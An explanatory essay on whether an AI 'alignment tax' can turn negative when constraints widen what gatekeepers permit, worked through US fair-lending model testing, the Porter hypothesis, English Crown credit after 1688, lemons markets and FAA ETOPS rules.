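# When Constraints Imposed for Trustworthiness Expand What a System Is Permitted to Do

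## What an alignment tax is, and the lending terms the argument uses

In AI safety, an alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make an AI system do what people want. A constraint might make up for its tax if a regulator, investor or customer who would refuse the unconstrained system will accept the constrained one, though most writing on the subject treats the tax as a burden that somebody must be persuaded to bear. Consumer lending is a good place to test this idea because US lenders have worked under anti-discrimination law for about fifty years and have relied on algorithms for most of that time.

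Suppose a bank has a new model for deciding who gets a personal loan. The model predicts defaults better than the old one, so the bank loses money every month it delays using the new one. The bank is waiting because nobody has yet checked whether the model turns down Black applicants or women much more often than other people. If it does, a federal examiner may ask why the bank chose it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who do this kind of checking. When tests find a disparity in a model that a lender wants to launch, staff often write a memo for the regulator covering the model's variables, its performance, the test results, and whether the lender found a fairer version and why it did or didn't adopt it. The business side makes the final decision, and an executive can overrule the fair lending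 team and accept the legal risk. The bank pays for all this work, and the question is whether a model it can safely use is worth more than the work costs.

### The alignment tax and its parts

An alignment tax is usually defined as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. This definition appears in LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum used by much of the field. "Tax" is a loose word, since the cost can be developers' time, computing power or worse performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase back at least to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

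With no alignment tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so a developer must either deploy an unaligned system or go without one. The wiki's writers expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

Christiano's two responses are to pay the tax or to reduce it. Paying can mean persuading a single company to pay it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* adds that it can also mean helping groups coordinate to pay it together. Reducing the tax means favouring algorithms that are easy to align, or making existing ones easier to align.

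*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote from his experience aligning language models at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development cost and delay. The performance tax is the drop in a model's score on some capability after alignment. Leike suggests converting this loss into computing power. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%, because each task takes twice the computation. Development cost covers researchers, computing and the people who rate a model's answers. For InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guesses that this was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. Delay is the time between having a raw model and having one fit to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3, and the team later reduced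 it to about three.

The bank's costs divide the same way. A fairer model may predict a little worse. Finding it takes staff and computing, and a few people Black and colleagues interviewed described searches through thousands of candidate models. Delay comes partly from how banks organise the work. Many separate the people who build a model from the people who test it for bias, so that nobody can accuse the builders of using applicants' race. Some builders never see the test results and are told only that they must change the model, so they have to guess how.

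Leike argues for keeping these taxes low because of competition. Where customers can easily switch, even a 10% performance tax could drive many of them away in the long run. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and those two became more widely used, though Leike grants that the products also differed in other ways. The argument holds only if nobody enforces a common standard. Lenders are subject to an enforced common standard, or were until recently, which is a large part of why the lending case is interesting.

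### Two meanings of a negative tax

The wiki's best case is a tax of zero. The tax could in principle be negative, as the 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues. A negative tax means that the aligned or constrained system is worth more to its developer than the unconstrained one. This can happen in two different ways, which are easy to confuse.

The constraint may make the system better at its task. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises a model's benchmark scores, and that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. In lending, a bank might drop a variable for legal reasons and find that its model makes better predictions about new borrowers without it.

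A constraint may also leave the system no better, or perhaps slightly worse, while more people agree to let it be used. The gain then comes entirely from a wider permitted scope, which is the set of uses, users and data that the system's gatekeepers allow. A gatekeeper is anyone who can refuse a use, including a regulator, a court, an investor, an insurer, a customer or the developer's own release committee.

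Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose an unconstrained credit model earns $100 on each application it handles, and the bank's gatekeepers will let it handle 10,000 applications a year. That makes $1,000,000. A constrained version earns only $97 per application, but the gatekeepers will let it handle 12,000, which makes $1,164,000. As long as the constraint costs less than $164,000 a year in staff, testing and delay, the bank comes out ahead with the worse model. In general, write *v* for the value of each use, *n* for the number of permitted uses and *c* for the added cost, with 0 marking the unconstrained system and 1 the constrained one. The tax is negative when

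*v*₁*n*₁ − *c* > *v*₀*n*₀.

If the constraint improves the system, *v* rises. If it only widens permission, *n* rises and *v* may well fall.

The sign also depends on what we compare the constrained model with. If the bank had been free to use the unconstrained model on all 12,000 applications, it would have earned $1,200,000, and the constraint would have been an ordinary cost. So a lender whose rivals can ignore the rules has much less to gain from following them. And permission that the lender would have had without a rule doesn't count as a benefit of that rule.

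### How a credit model decides

A credit model learns from past loans with known outcomes and estimates the chance that a new applicant will default. The lender then sets a cutoff and approves applicants whose estimated chance of default is below it.

Real systems involve more steps. The law firm Relman Colfax spent about three years as independent monitor of Upstart, an online lending platform that uses machine learning and information about borrowers' education. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains that Upstart's model first predicts each applicant's chance of defaulting and of repaying early. A pricing engine then turns those predictions into an interest rate. The platform still uses a cutoff, but applies it to the rate, declining applicants whose rate is above every eligible lender's maximum.

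The cutoff also turns differences in scores into differences in who gets a loan. In an example from Charles River Associates' *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023), 50% of one group and 70% of another score 600 or below. A lender that approves only people who score above 600 will approve 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. A different cutoff would change these shares even if the model stayed the same.

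Lenders often judge the model itself by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. For example, two past borrowers who defaulted and five who repaid make ten pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. If the model ranks the defaulter as riskier in seven of those pairs, its AUC is 0.7. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

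AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. A model that halved everyone's estimated risk would have the same AUC but could lose the bank a lot of money. Perhaps for that reason, fair lending teams use different measures. Black and colleagues found that some used AUC, some used simple accuracy, some forecast the dollars lost, and some used KS, the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and repayers. A claim that a fairness constraint reduces a lender's "performance" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

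### When a model counts as discriminatory

The two federal laws that matter most here are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers credit of every kind, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers home loans. Together they prohibit discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, age, disability and a few other characteristics. A protected group is a set of people who share one of these characteristics, such as women or Black applicants.

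Disparate treatment means using a protected characteristic, or a close stand-in for it, in the decision. Good intentions are no defence, and a business reason may not be one either. With limited exceptions, mostly involving age, a lender can't use the characteristic in its model. Courts and agencies have not clearly defined a close stand-in, but Relman Colfax's initial report on Upstart (2021) describes the common understanding of one as a variable that predicts default solely or largely because it correlates with the protected characteristic. The standard example is a small geographic area, because American neighbourhoods are so segregated by race.

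Disparate impact needs neither intent nor a forbidden variable. It concerns a practice that is neutral on its face and still falls harder on a protected group. The analysis has three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage? If it doesn't, the analysis stops.
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay? If it doesn't, it is unlawful.
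3. Could another model meet that need with less of a disadvantage to the group? If so, the lender must use the other model.

(Whether ECOA reaches disparate impact is now in dispute: the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes an April 2026 rule in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says it does not, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a lawsuit against that rule.)

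The other model in step 3 is a less discriminatory alternative, or LDA. The older way to look for one is to remove one variable at a time, retrain, and check whether the gap between groups shrinks while the model still predicts well. Most of the lenders' staff and advisers who described their methods to Black and colleagues still relied on this method. A few described generating many models and choosing the fairest of those within 1–2% of the original's performance.

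Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on how much performance an LDA may lose before it stops meeting the business need. Relman Colfax's final report on Upstart (2024) proposes estimating the range in which the existing model is likely to perform, and accepting any alternative that falls inside it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, which can rule out an alternative over a tiny but statistically significant loss. It argued that the lenders and investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax concedes that a court might side with Upstart, but the monitor has a strong practical point. A lender has tuned its existing model to do as well as possible on a chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score a little lower on that measure, and lenders will rarely find an LDA if it has to match the original exactly.

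A model can also predict less accurately for one group than for another. Specialists call this differential validity, and it is a warning sign at step 2. Its absence does not decide the outcome of step 1, because a model can be equally accurate for every group and still approve far fewer people from one of them.

### Measuring the gap

The common measure for approvals at step 1 is the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 54% of white applicants, the AIR is 45/54, or about 0.83.

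Outside mortgages, lenders usually don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. In Upstart's case, an applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

The lender's ratio of 0.83 passes one common threshold, 0.80, which comes from a rule of thumb in employment law. It fails the 0.90 threshold that many lenders use in their own reviews. To reach 0.90, the lender would have to approve 48.6% of Black applicants, or 36 more in every thousand. Relman Colfax defends the stricter threshold, arguing that credit models are much easier to experiment with than hiring tests. A modeller can change the inputs, rerun the model and see how both accuracy and approvals change.

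Under the method that Relman Colfax used, a ratio below 0.90 that is unlikely to be due to chance triggers a search for an LDA. It does not mean that the lender broke the law. The threshold also keeps small disparities from blocking large improvements. In one of the firm's examples, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The decline for women could rule out the model if every decline counted, but it doesn't because 0.98 is still above 0.90.

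Upstart decided to run a search when the ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a newer search method, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and feeds corrections back to it. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when the ratio falls below 0.80, so a lender with a ratio of 0.83 would get the older kind of search. Relman Colfax recommended using the newer method, if it works, for every ratio below 0.90.

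## The argument that a constraint can widen permission, premise by premise

The claim that a constraint can pay for itself by widening permission rests on five premises:

1. A gatekeeper is withholding permission because it lacks assurance, meaning evidence or commitments that would persuade it to agree.
2. The constraint supplies that assurance.
3. The constraint costs less than the added uses are worth.
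4. The assurance tracks real trustworthiness.
5. The added use is good on balance.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, the developer gains. Suppose a bank is holding back a new credit model only because of the questions an examiner would ask. The bank can answer those questions with a fairer version and a thorough memo, which together cost less than the extra loans earn. The bank therefore gains, but this reasoning doesn't require the memo to be right. If the bank's tests had missed a real disparity, it would make the same money, at least until someone discovered the disparity.

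To show that society gains, the argument also needs premises 4 and 5. The gatekeeper was refusing because it couldn't tell safe uses from harmful ones, and if it relies on evidence unrelated to trustworthiness, it will let in both. People might still benefit, but only by luck. A trustworthy system can also do things that aren't worth doing, as when a scrupulously fair credit model makes loans that leave its borrowers worse off.

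The word "because" in premise 1 also matters, since some refusals have nothing to do with assurance. If a lender's investors have no more money to put in, for example, a fairer model won't get the lender more funding.

### The break-even point

The earlier inequality is more useful with the lost performance written as a share. Let *N*₀ and *N*₁ be the permitted uses without and with the constraint, *v* the value of each use without it, *t* the fraction of that value that the constraint takes away, and *K* its fixed cost. The constraint pays if

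(1 − *t*)·*v*·*N*₁ − *K* > *v*·*N*₀.

Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year and earns $200 on each, for a total of $20 million. With the constraint it could handle 130,000, but the constraint costs $1 million a year to run. If the model lost no performance, the lender would earn $26 million, or $25 million after that cost, which is $5 million more than before. The value of each application could therefore fall by up to 5/26, or about 19%, before the lender was no better off with the constraint.

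That is larger than the 1–2% of performance that some fair lending teams are willing to give up, but the two figures measure different things. Here *t* is a share of profit, and a small drop in a model's accuracy can reduce the profit on a loan by a much larger share.

The 19% break-even loss also assumes that the new applications are as valuable as the old ones. If a lender already serves its best customers, the next 30,000 applications may be worth only $100 each, which lowers the break-even loss to about 9%. The effect is the same if there is a 50% chance that the gatekeeper refuses after the lender has committed to the constrained model.

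Most of the danger of a net loss comes from the old uses, because the constraint lowers the value of all 130,000 applications, including the 100,000 that the lender could have handled without it. If the lender could keep its old model for those and use the constrained model only for the new ones, it could lose 83% of the value of each new application without ending up worse off. Developers therefore have good reason to want constraints that apply only where the permission is new. That would be awkward for a bank, because having a fairer model and not using it would more or less show that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

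At one extreme, *N*₀ is zero. The gatekeeper permits nothing without the constraint, so almost any constraint is worthwhile. The lender in the example could lose 96% of the value of each application and still cover the $1 million cost. At the other extreme, *N*₁ equals *N*₀, and the gatekeeper permits no more with the constraint than without it. The constraint is then worthwhile only if it makes the system better at its job, which means *t* is negative. With 100,000 applications, the improvement would have to be more than 5%.

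### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have argued for decades about whether regulation can improve a business in this way. In *How Can Environmental Regulation Impact Markets and Trade Patterns?*, Farber, Downing and Taylor describe the Porter hypothesis as the idea that stricter environmental rules can make a country more competitive by encouraging innovation. In the weak version, regulation leads firms to innovate, while in the strong version those innovations also more than repay the cost of complying.

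The weak version has good empirical support. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. The strong version has less support. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, also found that regulation leads to cleaner technology, but concluded that the benefits don't appear large enough to outweigh the costs to regulated firms.

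Some later work is more favorable. Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*, found support for both versions, with larger benefits for innovation and exports in countries whose production is more polluting. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, found that environmental taxes raise productivity and research spending in developed economies but have little effect in developing ones. But these results are for countries, and a country can gain from a rule while the firms subject to it lose. The 2017 review is more relevant to a single developer hoping that better engineering will offset the burden of a constraint, and its findings are discouraging.

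The permission argument doesn't depend on the Porter hypothesis. A factory that saves fuel because of a pollution limit benefits even without permission to do anything new, while a lender whose model is slightly worse because of a constraint benefits only if it gets such permission.

### Commitment

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, uses company law to explain how giving up some freedom can persuade others. Textbooks list two legal privileges of a corporation, the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. The "right" to be sued, Schelling writes, "is the power to make a promise." Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company immune from lawsuits would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, since the other side would have no remedy if the company broke its word.

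A promise of this kind is necessary whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. It works only if the other side can see the commitment, because otherwise the company has given up its freedom for nothing. If the other side can't observe whether the company kept its promise, the agreement may have to refer to something visible that isn't quite what anyone wanted. For example, an employer pays a salesman for sales because it can't measure skill and effort. Lending tests have the same weakness, since an examiner can count approvals by group much more easily than see why the model made them. This is one way for premise 2 to hold while premise 4 fails.

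The English Crown's debts are the best-known historical case. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how badly the Stuart kings treated their creditors. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8%, and it repaid the loan in 1628. Given this record, the Crown got much of its credit in this period by threatening people.

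After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king lost much of his power to cheat his lenders, and the state could borrow far more than before. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the sort of people who lent money. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. The Bank of England, which opened in 1694, handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s.

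Historians have disputed this account. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high for decades after the Revolution and even rose. Stasavage found that the government's credibility depended on which party controlled Parliament, so a formal constraint reassured lenders only as far as they trusted the people who would enforce it.

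*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) seems to give the best reply. Charging an untrustworthy king more interest gives him more reason to default, so lenders who distrust a king mostly protect themselves by lending less and for shorter periods. A change should therefore show up in the amount of long-term lending, which rose very sharply. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, so *N*₀ in the formula was zero for long-term loans. The debt was £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. War with France explains why the government wanted the money, but earlier kings had wanted money for wars too.

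People may still resist constraints that benefit them. According to Cox, William III resisted giving Parliament a veto over new national debt until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war. The lenders' confidence also did not show whether the borrowing was good on balance. North and Weingast credit the borrowing with a critical role in defeating France, so it presumably helped England at France's expense.

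### Certification

A commitment restricts what someone can do later, while a certificate gives evidence of what a product is like now. A certificate can help even when nobody intends to cheat. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain the problem that arises when sellers know much more about a product than buyers do.

Suppose half the cars on sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they leave the market. Buyers work out that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though a price between $8,000 and $10,000 would have suited both sides.

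Now suppose a mechanic whom buyers trust will inspect a car for $500. The owner of a good car can sell it for up to $10,000 and keep up to $9,500 after the fee, which is more than the $8,000 she was holding out for. The inspection opens a market that was closed, even though it doesn't improve the car. Buyers are the gatekeepers here, and they were refusing even though no law required it.

A government can go further and ban products below some minimum quality. Leland, in *Quacks, lemons and licensing* (1979), found that minimum standards make people better off in a number of such markets, though they generally aren't the best possible solution. A profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Established firms have a reason to prefer a high standard, because it keeps out competitors. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, revisited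 the model and found that a lemons problem isn't enough on its own to justify a minimum standard.

According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledges that options such as certification would probably do better than licensing, even where licensing makes people better off. Certification can only add to the uses that people will accept, because uncertified products stay on sale for anyone who wants them cheap. A minimum standard such as licensing takes those products off the market, so it removes some uses while adding others, and the firms that gain may do so at the expense of those it shut out.

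### How twin-engine airliners got permission to cross oceans

Aviation offers a more detailed case, because the regulator wrote down what it required before allowing each longer flight. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over the ocean has to reach an airport on the remaining one. In 1936, US operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. From 1953, no point on the route could be more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport at the aircraft's one-engine cruising speed in still air. The same limit applied to three-engine aircraft until 1964 but did not apply to four-engine aircraft.

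*Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, describes how this changed. As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed for permission to fly twin-engine airplanes from the United States to Europe. The FAA responded with graduated limits known as ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations. Each limit had its own conditions. The table gives the main ones under the guidance in force before 2007, with the 2007 extension in the last row.

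| Maximum diversion time | When and where | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, Caribbean | No minimum period of experience |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, with fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02; 12 months' experience with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | No more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; 12 months' experience at 120 minutes |
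| 207 minutes | 2000, North Pacific | An existing 180-minute approval, and weather or airport conditions that ruled out a normal 180-minute flight |
| 240 minutes and more | 2007, certain regions | Among other things, satellite voice communication and flight plans that allow for wind |

The shutdown rate matters because a longer diversion gives the remaining engine more time to fail. A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours means one shutdown every 50,000 hours. If failures are independent, the remaining engine has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion.

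An airline needed two approvals, one for the type of aircraft and one for its own operation. For the aircraft, the FAA normally wanted about 250,000 engine-hours of service, enough to estimate the shutdown rate reliably. It also wanted at least three independent electrical generators and a cargo-hold fire suppression system that would last through the longest diversion with 15 minutes to spare.

The airline's obligations are mostly routine procedures and paperwork. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)*, the FAA's 2008 guidance, calls for a special maintenance programme and a check by a qualified mechanic before most extended flights, usually no more than two to four hours before departure. The airline must plan for an airport en route where the aircraft can land safely, and carry enough fuel to get there after losing an engine or cabin pressure. The FAA calls this approach "preclude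 and protect", which means preventing diversions and making sure that any that still happen end safely.

A new technology can't build up a service record in uses that nobody permits. The FAA has sometimes accepted other evidence instead. When Boeing introduced the 777, it could get approval for the new aircraft by testing it rigorously and showing that it lacked the design flaws of earlier models. Airlines could also get the 12-month requirements reduced.

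Many airlines sought ETOPS approval. Extended flights by twins rose from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. By 2007, twins had largely displaced three- and four-engine aircraft on North Atlantic routes (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). No airline had to apply for approval, so this growth is good evidence that the added flights were worth more than the cost. It helped that the costs fell mainly on the flights that the new permission made possible, since an airline could keep its ordinary maintenance programme for twins that stayed within an hour of an airport.

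The assurance largely tracked real safety, because an engine shutdown is the event the rule was meant to guard against. Before ETOPS, the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was the best the industry could do. Rates later fell to 0.01 or lower, and the FAA attributes much of the decline to ETOPS design and maintenance requirements.

Still, the shutdown rate is an imperfect measure. An airline with ten twins, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts it above a limit of 0.01 for the next twelve months. When the rate is high, the FAA therefore looks for a common cause rather than automatically withdrawing the approval. If the airline fails to fix the cause, the FAA can shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval. Engine records also don't cover everything that can go wrong. In 2001 a twin landed without power at an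 airport in the eastern Atlantic after a fuel leak that its crew didn't know about. The 2007 rule required new designs to have a low-fuel warning.

The added flights saved time and fuel, which is the main argument that they were good on balance. They also took more people over places with bad weather and few airports. This may be an example of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. The FAA ties most permissions beyond 180 minutes to particular regions, partly to keep airlines from planning longer diversions than they need and partly to avoid giving anyone a new reason to let remote airports close.

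### Compared with what?

One objection is that the gatekeeper set the requirement that the constraint satisfies, so the developer is only regaining permission that the gatekeeper took away. Suppose that, on top of the $1 million, the constraint costs the lender with 130,000 possible applications 10% of the value of each. The lender is then $2.4 million better off than under its old permission, but $3.6 million worse off than with no gate.

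The FAA made this sort of mistake in drafting its 2007 rule, which extended many ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines that flew more than three hours from an airport. The draft counted new opportunities for these operators among the benefits. Commenters pointed out that nobody had ever restricted those flights, and the FAA conceded the point. The change may have had good safety reasons, but it didn't widen permission for these airlines, because *N*₁ was equal to *N*₀. The FAA put the cost to them and their US manufacturers at $7.7 million over 16 years.

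The objection has some force even for twin-engine aircraft. The 60-minute limit dated from 1953, and engines had improved greatly by 1985, so some of the freedom ETOPS gave airlines had been withheld for no good reason under an outdated rule. The same applies to permissions in lending. Upstart's no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was valuable because the bureau could otherwise have taken action against Upstart.

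But people often refuse to deal with those they distrust even when no regulator tells them to. London's merchants distrusted James I without being ordered to, and the buyers in Akerlof's market are wary of second-hand cars without any law requiring it. Abolishing the regulator would leave these refusals in place. A seller without constraints would still not reach every customer, so it makes little sense to say that the inspection costs her money compared with reaching them all.

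Other refusals would come later, after something went wrong. A lender without a gate might handle all 130,000 applications until a scandal drove away its investors or brought in a regulator. This risk may support the constraint less than its defenders hope. Suppose a scandal would cost the lender a full year's earnings, $26 million, and the constraint would certainly prevent it. Giving up $3.6 million every year would be justified only if the chance of a scandal were at least 14% a year. If a scandal would shut the lender out for five years, the threshold falls to about 3%. A firm may also ignore the part of the danger that falls on its competitors, since its failure can turn gatekeepers against them too.

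The right comparison depends on who is making it. A developer choosing between two systems this year has to accept the existing gate, and the gain to that developer is real money. A legislator deciding whether the gate should exist can't count that gain as a reason to create it, and has to ask how much harm the gate prevents.

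## What fairness constraints cost in predictive accuracy

The break-even formula depends on *t*, the share of performance that a constraint takes away. Lenders and their critics disagree about whether that share must be above zero. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, says in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that there shouldn't be a trade-off. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending, writes that in its experience the trade-off is common. They are partly making different comparisons. Hoopes compared machine learning with older credit models, and a better model can be both fairer and more accurate. Relman Colfax compared a lender's model with fairer versions of the same model.

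### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Suppose a lender could plot every model it might build on a chart, with accuracy on one axis and a measure of fairness, such as the AIR, on the other. Most of the models would be pointless, because some other model would be both fairer and more accurate. The rest make up the fairness-accuracy frontier. Making a model on the frontier fairer means giving up some accuracy, but a lender whose model falls short of the frontier can improve both at once.

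A constraint can't raise the highest accuracy on this chart. Let *M* be the set of all the models and *C* the smaller set that meets a fairness requirement. Since every model in *C* is also in *M*,

highest accuracy in *C* ≤ highest accuracy in *M*.

The lender could pick any model that meets the fairness requirement even if the requirement didn't exist. If the most accurate model, or one tied with it, meets the requirement, the lender loses no accuracy. Otherwise, the lender has to use a less accurate model.

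This proof assumes that the lender judges all the models on the same data and by the same measure, and that it can find the best model in each set. In practice, lenders try only a tiny fraction of possible models. Their records may also misstate how often some groups repay, and they don't show how rejected applicants would have repaid. For each of these reasons, a constraint could reduce accuracy only slightly, or even improve it.

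### A lower cutoff for poorer neighbourhoods

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022), Meursault, Moulton and other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia estimated how much a constraint that does bind reduces predictive accuracy. They used credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. They trained a logistic regression model, which is an older method, and a machine learning model that combines many decision trees, and tested both on later years than those used for training. They then compared people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, where the median income is below 80% of the wider area's, with everybody else.

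The researchers measured fairness by the share of creditworthy people the model approves. With one cutoff for everybody, the machine learning model approved 91% of creditworthy people in better-off neighbourhoods and 85% in poorer ones. They closed this gap by lowering the cutoff only in poorer neighbourhoods.

Closing the gap between neighbourhoods cost about 0.6% of simulated profit, counting each repaid loan as a gain of one unit and each default as a loss of four. A lender that switched from the older model to machine learning at the same time still increased its profit, from just under 990 to just under 995 on a scale where 1,000 is the maximum, while the gap fell from 7 percentage points to zero. The lender could have earned the full 1,000 by adopting the better model without the constraint.

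The lower cutoff also lets in more people who will default. Out of every 1,000 people in poorer neighbourhoods, it approved 96 more who repaid and 18 more who didn't. Those 18 may be worse off for having been approved, since a default can bring debt collectors, court action and a lower credit score (Philadelphia Fed, *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*). The 0.6% also seems to be only a rough estimate, because by the researchers' formula, 96 extra repaid loans would more than make up for 18 extra defaults.

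A real lender would find this harder. The researchers could estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved because credit bureau records show how people repaid their other debts, but a lender usually can't. Meursault and colleagues acknowledge that US law may also forbid a separate cutoff for each kind of neighbourhood, because where people live is closely related to their race.

In 2022, Kozodoi and colleagues compared a range of fairness methods on real credit data, judging them by profit as well as accuracy. They found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at fairly low cost, and that methods which build fairness into a model's training balanced fairness and profit well.

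### Taking inputs away

The most familiar fairness constraint in lending bans the use of an input, such as the applicant's gender. In 2022, Kelley and colleagues simulated a ban on gender using a large public dataset from an international consumer lender. They found that the ban substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit.

Suppose that 90% of women and 80% of men with a certain kind of credit file repay, and that a lender approves anyone with at least an 88% chance of repaying. If the lender's model includes gender, the lender will approve only the women. If the model leaves gender out and half the applicants are women, it will give everyone the average chance of 85%, and the lender will reject them all. Creditworthy women will then be denied loans, and the lender will lose their business.

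This result is consistent with the proof about the frontier. Banning an input leaves fewer models to choose from, so the best available profit can't rise. But the proof doesn't show that a constraint meant to increase fairness will do so. In the machine learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced the extra discrimination to changes in how the developer builds and selects the other variables when gender is missing. Rebalancing the training data between men and women reduced this discrimination, with varying losses in accuracy and profit.

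Removing variables that merely correlate with group membership can fail too. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) built several underwriting models and asked financial technology companies to suggest fairer versions. Two of these versions dropped the variables that contributed most to the disparities, and they were much less accurate and hardly any fairer. A disparity usually comes from many variables, so dropping a few loses useful information and leaves most of the disparity in place. Many lenders still look for fairer models by removing one variable at a time.

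### Searching among nearly equal models

A better approach is to choose among the many different models that can be almost equally accurate. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 applicants, and 60 of each model's mistakes are rejections of people who would have repaid. Of those 60 people, 30 are Black under the first model and 15 under the second. If 150 Black applicants in total would have repaid, the first model approves 80% of them and the second approves 90%. A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model and may never discover that it exists.

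Blattner and colleagues tested three more automated ways to find such models. One method changes what the training process tries to minimise, from prediction error alone to

prediction error + *w* × disparity.

With *w* at zero, the lender gets an ordinary model. Raising *w* puts more weight on fairness during training, so the lender can produce a range of models by varying it. Another method combines this weighting with adversarial debiasing, which uses a second model as a check and which Upstart later adopted. The last method is to try many combinations of variables and settings without using information about protected groups. A separate team can then compare the resulting models' fairness and accuracy.

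All three methods did much better than dropping variables, and the improvements held up on a second set of applicants with a different makeup. No method was best for every model and fairness measure. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview by FinRegLab, the research organisation that ran the project with Stanford, includes a chart of the results. The chart covers AUCs from about 0.855 to 0.870 and AIRs from about 0.72 to 0.80. The differences in accuracy are therefore small, but even the fairest models on the chart seem to fall well short of an AIR of 0.90.

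When a search finds nothing, the lender still can't be sure that no fairer model exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, designed a method that can settle the question for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cutoff. The method looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups in wrongful rejections, subject to two limits:

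- The share of good borrowers it rejects must be no higher than under the existing model.
- The share of defaulters it approves must be no higher than under the existing model.

An optimisation program then searches until it finds the fairest model or proves that no linear model meets both limits. The proof covers only linear models and the audit data, so a fairer model of another kind might still exist.

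The researchers ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two kinds of existing model and three sets of market conditions. They found a fairer alternative in every audit, and in 15 of them the improvement persisted on fresh data. In one audit, the gap between applicants with short and long credit histories fell from 10.2 to 2.3 percentage points on fresh data.

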